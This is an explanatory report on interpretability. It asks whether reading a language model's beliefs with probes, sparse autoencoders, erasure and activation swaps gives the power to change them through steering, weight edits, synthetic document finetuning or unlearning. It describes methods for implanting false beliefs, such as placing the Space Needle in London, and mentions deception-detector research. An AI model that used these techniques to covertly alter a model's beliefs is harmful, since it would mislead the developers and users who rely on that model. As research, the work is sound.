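# Does reading a language model's internal beliefs give the power to change them?

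## What reading and writing a belief mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. A good one assigns a high probability to "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is in", and a chatbot composes its answers by making one such prediction after another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain these predictions from the numbers inside the network. Some interpretability researchers look for beliefs, which are internal patterns that show what the model treats as true. Read access is the ability to tell from a model's internals what it represents, and it could help catch a model that asserts something it represents as false. Write access is the ability to make intended changes to what a model represents and acts on. It would let developers correct an outdated fact or remove dangerous knowledge from a model. This report asks whether having read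 access provides most of what write access requires.

### One fact on its way through a model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state, and every layer updates it by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

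Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, which encodes the kind of information that would be useful there, and a key for every earlier token, which encodes the kind of information that token contains. When a key matches the query, the head copies information from that key's token to the current one. Information only moves forward, so "Needle" can receive information from "Space" but not the reverse.

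The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, filters out the weak entries and compresses the result back to the original length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses an idealized example to explain how this can store a fact. Suppose one number in the expanded list is high exactly when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and one number in the output stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between the two then stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. In real models, a concept usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers, and the MLP turns the bridge's direction into a blend of the directions for its city, opening year and designer.

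Weights are the stored parameters that determine what the attention heads and MLPs compute. They stay the same across prompts, while the model computes new hidden states for each prompt. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in many passages, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using a smaller, more specialized set of texts or people's ratings of the model's answers.

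Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" through an early model of this type. On their account, the decisive step happens at the last token of the tower's name, where MLPs in the middle layers add what the weights associate with the name, including the city. Attention in the higher layers then copies the city to the final token, "downtown", and the model predicts "Seattle" from that token's last hidden state. This account is simplified, because attention heads also recall some facts while moving information, as Beckmann and Queloz point out.

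Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes from the philosophy of mind. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because people hold it even when they are asleep. A judgment that someone is actively making is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, dispositional attitudes would sit in the weights and occurrent ones in the hidden states. A change to hidden states lasts only as long as someone keeps making it, so a lasting change has to reach the weights. An observer who can read "Seattle" in a hidden state cannot tell from that state which of the model's billions of weights produced it.

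### What could count as a belief

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted. The theories differ in how much they require of a believer's internal workings. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having suitable tendencies, such as acting on it and drawing conclusions from it. Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if assuming that it does, and that it is rational, predicts its actions well. Representationalists require an internal structure that carries the proposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers these theories from least to most demanding and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, systems built around a language model, to have beliefs.

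In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a pragmatic view, close to the interpretationist's, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. On their view, an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for belief but not necessary. The choice of theory affects how we interpret a successful reading. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can tell true statements from false ones. A representationalist may say that the probe has located the belief, while a dispositionalist would say that it has located a sign of the belief, and that changing the sign might not change any of the model's tendencies.

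Talking about a model's beliefs doesn't require deciding whether models have minds. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes for this purpose, defined broadly enough that a thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature and has a target for it.

The most detailed proposal for what to look for inside a model comes from two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue for looking inside because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from outside don't work on language models. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers do, however, have complete access to its hidden states and weights. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can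 meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation, once decoded, is mostly right about things the model ought to know. Coherence means that it respects logic and meaning. If the decoded belief in "Paris is in France" is strong, the belief in its negation should be weak, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A tester can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer cannot be confident of both "even" and "odd". Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the interpreter's convenience.

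Use means that the model relies on the representation to work out what to output, as a person relies on a belief. Their example is a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

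Of the four standards, use is the only one that requires intervening on the model, and it bears most directly on write access. A model could compute a state that is accurate, coherent and uniform, and then never use it. A probe may also pick up the wrong property, because on any practical set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In that case, intervening on what the probe found would change something other than the belief.

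Some philosophers doubt that language models have any beliefs to read. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because the whole of training aims at predicting tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about the statistics of tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a goal with the means to it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. This reply is sound, but it only establishes that a token predictor could represent where the Space Needle is. Whether a particular model does so is an empirical question.

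A more troublesome doubt for anyone who wants to change a belief is that there may be no single thing to change. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, with different machinery for different topics. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as running many mechanisms in parallel, some using shallow word statistics and others more structured knowledge. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise the possibility that a model trained on text by millions of authors simulates agents, with beliefs that belong to whichever author the context brings up. Smith and colleagues add that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role, which makes it hard to tell a changed belief from a performance. If these doubts are right, "the model believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle" is shorthand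 for a collection of tendencies, such as completing a sentence with "Seattle", choosing Seattle in a quiz and sending a tourist to Washington State. These tendencies agree because the training text does, and changing one might not change the others.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used models' answers to test whether such tendencies are consistent with one another. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number per case from a model's answers to some of the questions, then used it to predict the model's answers to the rest. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones,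 which counts against the idea that strong models have only unrelated habits. But the number comes from outputs alone, so it doesn't show where in the model a belief could be read or changed. The cases also required judgment about material in the prompt rather than recall of a stored fact. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons, so a belief may belong to one conversation and not to the model in general.

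### From reading to writing

The claim that read access gives write access has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that anyone who can read a belief can change it, while the weak version is only that reading a belief makes it easier or safer to change.

A respectable argument supports the strong form. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a chief virtue of mechanistic explanations, in biology as in AI, is that they support intervention, because someone who knows which parts produce a phenomenon knows something about how to alter it. A language model seems the ideal case, since an engineer can overwrite any hidden state or weight, which no neuroscientist can do to a brain. Beckmann and Queloz say that once researchers know a feature plays a causal role, they can turn it off. Meng and colleagues called the computations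 behind factual recall "directly-editable".

The argument requires the reading to be an explanation, but a reading can be accurate without being one. A fuel gauge shows how much fuel is in the tank, but pushing its needle to "full" adds none. Williams and colleagues, crediting Herrmann and Levinstein, argue that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the model uses that state. Even a state the model uses may be one of several routes to the same answer. The strength of a belief also doesn't determine how hard it will be to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model supports a proposition from how stable that support is within the rest of what the model represents. Two propositions can have equally strong support but differ in stability.

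Changing a belief also requires deciding what the model should believe instead, which even perfect read access to the old belief would not settle. Hase and colleagues give the example of the edit "The Space Needle is in London", which comes without a source or any context. It is therefore unclear whether someone moved the tower or it was always there, and whether the model should now think that Seattle held its 1962 World's Fair without it.

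None of this rules out the weak form. A reading might narrow down where to intervene, help predict side effects on related facts, or show that a change has altered little beyond what the model says. Experiments can test the weak form by comparing changes that use a reading with changes made without looking inside the model, such as training it on new text. For the weak form to hold, the changes that use a reading must work better with similar resources.

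### Ways to write, and what a change must pass

Researchers have four main ways to write a belief. Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. A weight edit applies a computed change to selected weights, with the aim of replacing one fact with another. Training changes beliefs through examples. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), for instance, the examples are generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Removal, or unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge.

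Suppose someone has used one of these methods to make a model believe that the Space Needle is in London. Five checks, in rough order of difficulty, show how far the change extends.

1. The direct question. When a user asks where the Space Needle is, the model should answer "London". Even this is less simple than it looks. Hase and colleagues observe that a model can express 80% confidence by giving the answer a probability of 80%, or by writing that it is 80% sure, and an edit may alter one and miss the other.
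2. Other wordings and formats. The answer should hold up in a paraphrase, in a multiple-choice quiz, and in a task that never asks the question, such as writing code for a travel-planning app.
3. Related facts. The effect of changing one fact on others is the ripple effect, and it has a good side and a bad one. The tower's time zone and the currency for tickets should change. Big Ben and Seattle's other landmarks should stay where they are.
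4. Challenge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tell a model that its training included something false and instruct it to answer from first principles. They also have a second model argue against the claim for several turns.
5. Later training. Developers go on training their models for other purposes, and a change may fade in the process. After a removal, the worry is relearning, in which a little further training brings the knowledge back.

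A change to a model's belief is durable if it persists when someone rewords the question, asks related questions or challenges the answer, and if it survives later training. A new answer to the direct question shows only that the model's response to that one prompt has changed.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model edited to place the Space Needle in another city still gives Seattle's time zone for it, the editing method may be at fault. Hase and colleagues give two other possible explanations. The model may never have kept its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text, most of whom placed the tower in Seattle. The natural control is a fact the model learned in the ordinary way. If the model also gets the time zones of unedited landmarks wrong, the edit is not the cause. Slocum and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of belief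 depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining.

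## Reading a belief and testing whether the model uses it

Researchers usually read a belief with a probe. A high probe score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but researchers have to alter those states to learn whether the model uses it.

### Training a probe

A probe needs labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compiled sets of short statements whose truth a model was very likely to know. Each set had one topic and one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and some sets negated the statements with "not". They ran every statement through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the hidden state at a middle layer for the closing full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement.

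A linear probe turns each hidden state h into a score:

score = w · h + b

The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The weights w form a direction in the space of hidden states, and b shifts the cutoff so that a positive score means "true". Logistic regression, the standard method, adjusts w and b until the true training statements score high and the false ones low. A simpler method sets w to the mean difference, the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

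Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried to predict a model's eventual answer from its hidden states before it began reasoning. The largest of their four classifiers, with 6.3 million parameters, correctly classified about 96% of its training examples. None of the four exceeded 19% accuracy on new examples, and guessing would give about 18%.

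New examples are a weak test if they closely resemble the old ones, so Marks and Tegmark also tried their probes on topics they had left out of training. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

### Ruling out other explanations

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the intended label. The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels at random and retrain the probe, which should bring its score down to chance. In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which multiple-choice option a model would mention next. With shuffled labels, the probe was still right 43% of the time, when chance was 33%. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so some labels were more common than others. Han and colleagues did not count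 that experiment as evidence.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that learns to tell nouns from verbs, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label, so its accuracy on the control task measures its own capacity to learn. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that labelled parts of speech about as accurately. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task can be an easier and less language-like problem than the real task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control label.

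Neither check removes surface cues, which are properties that coincide with the label in the training data. The probability of the text is an obvious cue for truth, since a statement like "Paris is in France" is both true and likely. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on statements where probability and truth differ, so the truth probes had detected more than the probability of the text.

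Another cue is association, since "Beijing" and "China" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn this association instead of truth. Adding the negated statements to the training set removes that cue, and improved performance on other topics. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that their probes might track "commonly believed" or "verifiable" instead of "true".

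### Reading without labels

Training a probe requires knowing what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a catalogue of candidate features from unlabelled hidden states. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder expands a hidden state h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

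rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training runs millions of hidden states through the SAE and adjusts its weights to reduce a sum of two penalties:

loss = (distance between h and rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt state. The second, weighted by the constant λ, penalizes using many features at once. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the strongest few dozen features. In either case, each feature has its own direction, which is the column of W₂ that the decoder uses to add the feature to the rebuilt state.

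To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and look for what they have in common. If a feature is strong in passages about the Space Needle, Pike Place Market and the Seahawks, a person or another language model might label it "Seattle". This label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by predicting the feature's strength on new passages, including ones where it should be weak. The strongest examples can mislead, because a feature that seems to represent "Seattle" may also respond weakly to many other American cities. The SAE may not have a feature for the belief a researcher wants to study. It is also trained to reconstruct hidden states whether or not later layers use the information in them, so its features need the same causal tests as a probe.

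### What probes have found

Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that a general representation of truth emerges as models get larger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, as if the model were representing something other than truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

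In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues later showed one way training can produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so knowing whether the earlier statements were true helped predict the next one. The model first memorized individual facts and then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true from false. The researchers found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

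Probes can also detect things that a model's output gives no sign of. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong answer to an earlier step in the text, such as one that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random corrupted example above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.) The best measure based on the model's output, such as how confidently it predicted each token, scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged in their answers.

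The controls in this experiment were good. When the probe read only the last token, its score before the first layer was 0.5, so the signal came from the model's processing, not the token itself. Holding out whole problems made almost no difference. Probes trained on four kinds of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so they probably hadn't just learned what each kind of error looks like.

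But the same probes predicted whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. These estimates are rough because the models solved fewer than a third of even the clean problems, which left few cases in which the planted error could have caused the wrong answer. Still, the models' internal representation of the error had no visible connection to what they did about it. Goel and colleagues describe their finding as decodability, not causation.

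### Why a high score does not show use

A probe can test every one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards except use. A small constructed case shows why.

Suppose a model's hidden state contains just two numbers, M and Z. M is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Z is +1 if the user seems to like the statement and −1 otherwise. The model outputs "true" when Z is positive and "false" when it is negative. A probe that reads M will be right every time, but changing M has no effect on the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) uses an abstract version of this case to prove that decodability does not imply use. Under the paper's definition, a model uses M only if setting M to different values changes the output. If the users in a test seemed to like exactly the true statements, the model would answer every question correctly, and an observer who never intervened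 would conclude that it relied on M.

Real models also carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained older kinds of language network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group of networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with around 80% accuracy, nearly the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations that the networks started with. But networks that started without these representations also encoded properties irrelevant to their task, and in an artificial task they encoded random noise.

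### Erasing the information

One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this in five steps with BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that lies along w: new h = h − (w · h)w. The probe now gives every state the same score.
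3. Train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced it, explains that several directions often carry part of the same information, so one subtraction is seldom enough.
4. Let the model continue from the altered states and measure its performance.
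5. Run two controls. Remove the same number of random directions, which should do less damage, and give the model the erased label back, which should restore its performance.

Probes could tell from BERT's hidden states where phrases began and ended, with accuracies of 85% and 83%. Erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94% when the input included the word to be predicted. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 1.5 points. Erasing information about parts of speech did much more damage. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property hurt word prediction.

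INLP removes too much. To erase detailed part-of-speech labels, it deleted 585 of the 768 directions in the hidden states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. For detailed parts of speech, INLP cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing random directions cut it to 5%, so INLP's drop was not evidence that BERT used the property.

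They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Mean projection removes only a mean-difference direction for each label. LEACE makes the average hidden state the same for every label while changing the hidden states as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if these averages match. The main idea of the proof is that the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average, so if the averages match, no direction can separate the groups on average.

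| Erased from BERT: detailed parts of speech | Word prediction after erasing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 15% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 65% | 94% |
| LEACE | 71% | 94% |

Using the precise methods, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues concluded that BERT does use parts of speech, though much less than the INLP result would suggest. The newer methods also work on larger models. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A less precise method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

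INLP's tendency to remove too much doesn't undermine the result on phrase boundaries, because the model still performed normally after the erasure. But the result is limited because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept after linear erasure. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so a model that performs normally after an erasure might not use the information, or might use it in a form that the erasure missed.

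### Swapping and shifting hidden states

The opposite of erasing information is putting it in, by swapping hidden states between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, explains that erasure tests whether a model's behaviour depends on some information, while swapping tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

Marks and Tegmark swapped hidden states between two prompts to decide where to place their probes. They gave a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for the label. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved all the hidden states. In the Chicago prompt, they replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from the Toronto run and recorded how far each replacement moved the model from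 FALSE toward TRUE. Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The states at the end of the statement seemed most likely to hold its truth value.

The next test was to push those states along a probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark took a direction learned from statements about cities and added it to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for changing true to false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as well. A direction that works on a topic it wasn't learned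 from is good evidence that the model uses something close to truth when it labels statements.

This test can't fully separate truth from probability, because the true Spanish statements are nearly always the more probable ones. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth. The experiment also measured only the label that the model gave next. It did not check whether the model would go on to draw conclusions from a statement it had been made to call true.

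Han and colleagues asked whether a probe that finds the final answer in a model's hidden states, partway through its written reasoning, shows that the model has already decided. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, puzzles with several candidate answers and read its hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to be named was right 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. An answer probe may therefore detect the next name to be written rather than a decision. However, a larger Qwen model showed the reverse on multiple-choice exam questions, where its final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention.

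To test for causation, Han and colleagues pushed the hidden states in the direction that most increased the probe's score for a chosen candidate. They had required in advance that this push be able to change the answer when applied where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers there. The push did affect the model, since it altered the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions. But because it failed even where the answer is written, a failure earlier in the reasoning would not show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Han and colleagues therefore called the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion either way.

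In an exploratory follow-up, they took the model's whole hidden state just before it named one candidate and replaced it with one saved from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. This is not very surprising, because the state before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to produce that word. More interestingly, the final answer hardly ever changed (0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% with no swap), so in this setting, controlling what the model wrote next gave almost no control over what it concluded.

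### Othello-GPT

The clearest case of a reading leading directly to a successful change comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

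In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the model's only task was to predict the next one. It was never given a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the model still made errors only 0.02% of the time when Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

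They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues altered it. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. The method was the same as in ordinary training, except that it changed the hidden state instead of the weights. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because the model could still use unedited information about the earlier moves. So they repeated the edit at each later layer, and the model stopped reversing it.

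If the model uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have been in the training data, so the model must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

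Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a disc's category switches after every move. With those labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, up from 75%. The better reading also made the model's board much easier to edit, because adding a single vector at each layer could replace the step-by-step adjustment. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, which was not much of an improvement because the earlier method had already worked almost perfectly. Adding the direction for "empty" could also remove a disc from the board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

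Later work has strengthened the case that models learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

Several things made Othello-GPT unusually easy to change. A short program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves, so the researchers had millions of perfectly labelled examples. The model had only one task, and the board is nearly indispensable for it. The rules also determine exactly which moves are legal after a disc is flipped, so the researchers could check the effects of a change against a complete list. No such list exists for an edit that makes a language model place the Space Needle in London.

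Even so, the model had other ways to find legal moves besides using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors, so the model was apparently using both the board and the simpler rules. A language model can probably use many more such shortcuts for everyday facts.

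The edits also changed only the model's representation of one position in one game. Neither team altered the weights, so on the next run the model would compute the original board from the same moves.

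## Why the best direction for reading is often not the best for changing

When Marks and Tegmark pushed false statements toward "true", the mean-difference direction worked much better than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified statements about equally well. Probe and steering directions are easy to interchange because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but the best direction for each task is usually different. Reading a concept well requires cancelling noise, while steering well requires changing the concept without changing much else.

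### Why a good probe tilts away from the concept

Suppose a probe scores each hidden state h by w · h. How well the scores separate true statements from false ones depends on the gap between the two average scores and on how widely the scores spread within each class. The gap is w · Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference. The spread depends on the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies among statements of the same class, and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. The best probe maximizes

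separation = (w · Δμ) / √(w · Σw)

At the maximum, any tiny change to w must alter the top and bottom of this fraction in the same proportion. That happens only when Σw is a multiple of Δμ, so the best direction is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other way of scoring the hidden states has a higher AUROC.

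Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average for true statements than for false ones, and the second has the same average for both, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A probe along the mean difference uses only the first number, and its AUROC is 0.76. The second number contains no information about truth by itself, but it can be used to remove most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first leaves the gap at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19, which raises the AUROC to 0.95. The formula Σ⁻¹Δμ gives this same direction, (1, −0.9), up to scale.

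Suppose someone uses this probe to steer. Scaled to length 1, its direction is (0.74, −0.67). A push of length 1 in this direction raises the first number by only 0.74, compared with 1 for a push along the mean difference, and lowers the second by 0.67. The two numbers normally rise and fall together, so moving them in opposite directions produces a combination the model rarely encounters.

Brain researchers met this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, while a pattern is the effect that the signal has on the measurements. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts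 the second channel from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size, 1 and −1, even though only the first contains the brain signal. A surgeon who used the filter's weights to locate that signal could operate in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues also prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data recovers its pattern. In the two-number example, this turns the filter (1, −0.9) into a multiple of the pattern (1, 0). A filter and its pattern point the same way if the measurements are uncorrelated and vary equally, but brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

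The better direction for steering depends on how the rest of the model uses the hidden state, so none of this proves that the mean difference steers better. The example assumed that the model's later layers respond only to the first number. If they instead subtract the noise as the probe does, a unit push along the probe's direction changes their output by 1.35, compared with 1 for a unit push along the mean difference. The push along the probe's direction still shifts the second number by 0.67, which matters if the model uses that number for something else.

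### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading and steering directions are related for concepts that show in a model's choice of the next word. The model stores a vector for every word and compares it with the last hidden state h:

log-odds of "queen" over "king" = h · (vector for "queen" − vector for "king")

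If the difference between "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", that shared direction, r, reads the concept male/female from the hidden state. A steering direction s for the same concept must increase this reading, so s · r must be positive. It must also not change the reading of any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French, so s · r′ must be zero for the reading direction r′ of each such concept.

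These conditions can make s and r point in different directions. Suppose a model reads the target concept along (1, −0.9) and an independent concept along (0, 1). Adding the target's reading direction to the hidden state would lower the reading of the other concept by 0.9. The steering direction is (1, 0), because only a push along it raises the target and leaves the other concept unchanged.

The causal inner product replaces the ordinary product r · r′ with r · Mr′, with the matrix M chosen to make the result zero for every pair of independent concepts. Park and colleagues prove that multiplying a concept's reading direction by this M gives its steering direction. In the example, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere turns the reading direction (1, −0.9) into the steering direction (0.19, 0). For a real model, Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix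 of the word vectors, assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They used this estimate to construct steering vectors for LLaMA-2 from pairs of words.

In theory, therefore, multiplying a probe's weights by M gives the direction for steering. Adding the weights directly to a hidden state skips that step. Training gives no reason to think the step is unnecessary, because doubling one number in every hidden state and halving the matching number in every word vector changes the angles between directions but not the model's predictions.

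Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point about units more abstractly in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If one of the numbers changes from metres to centimetres, a shift of 2 becomes 200, but a probe weight of 3 has to become 0.03 to keep the score the same. They prove that no rule can convert probes into shifts in every coordinate system without a given inner product. The mean difference is already a shift, so it needs no conversion.

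The theory also concerns an ideal reading direction, but a trained probe may pick up surface cues. It describes the last hidden state, while researchers usually probe and steer in the middle layers, where a change goes through many more processing steps before it affects the next word.

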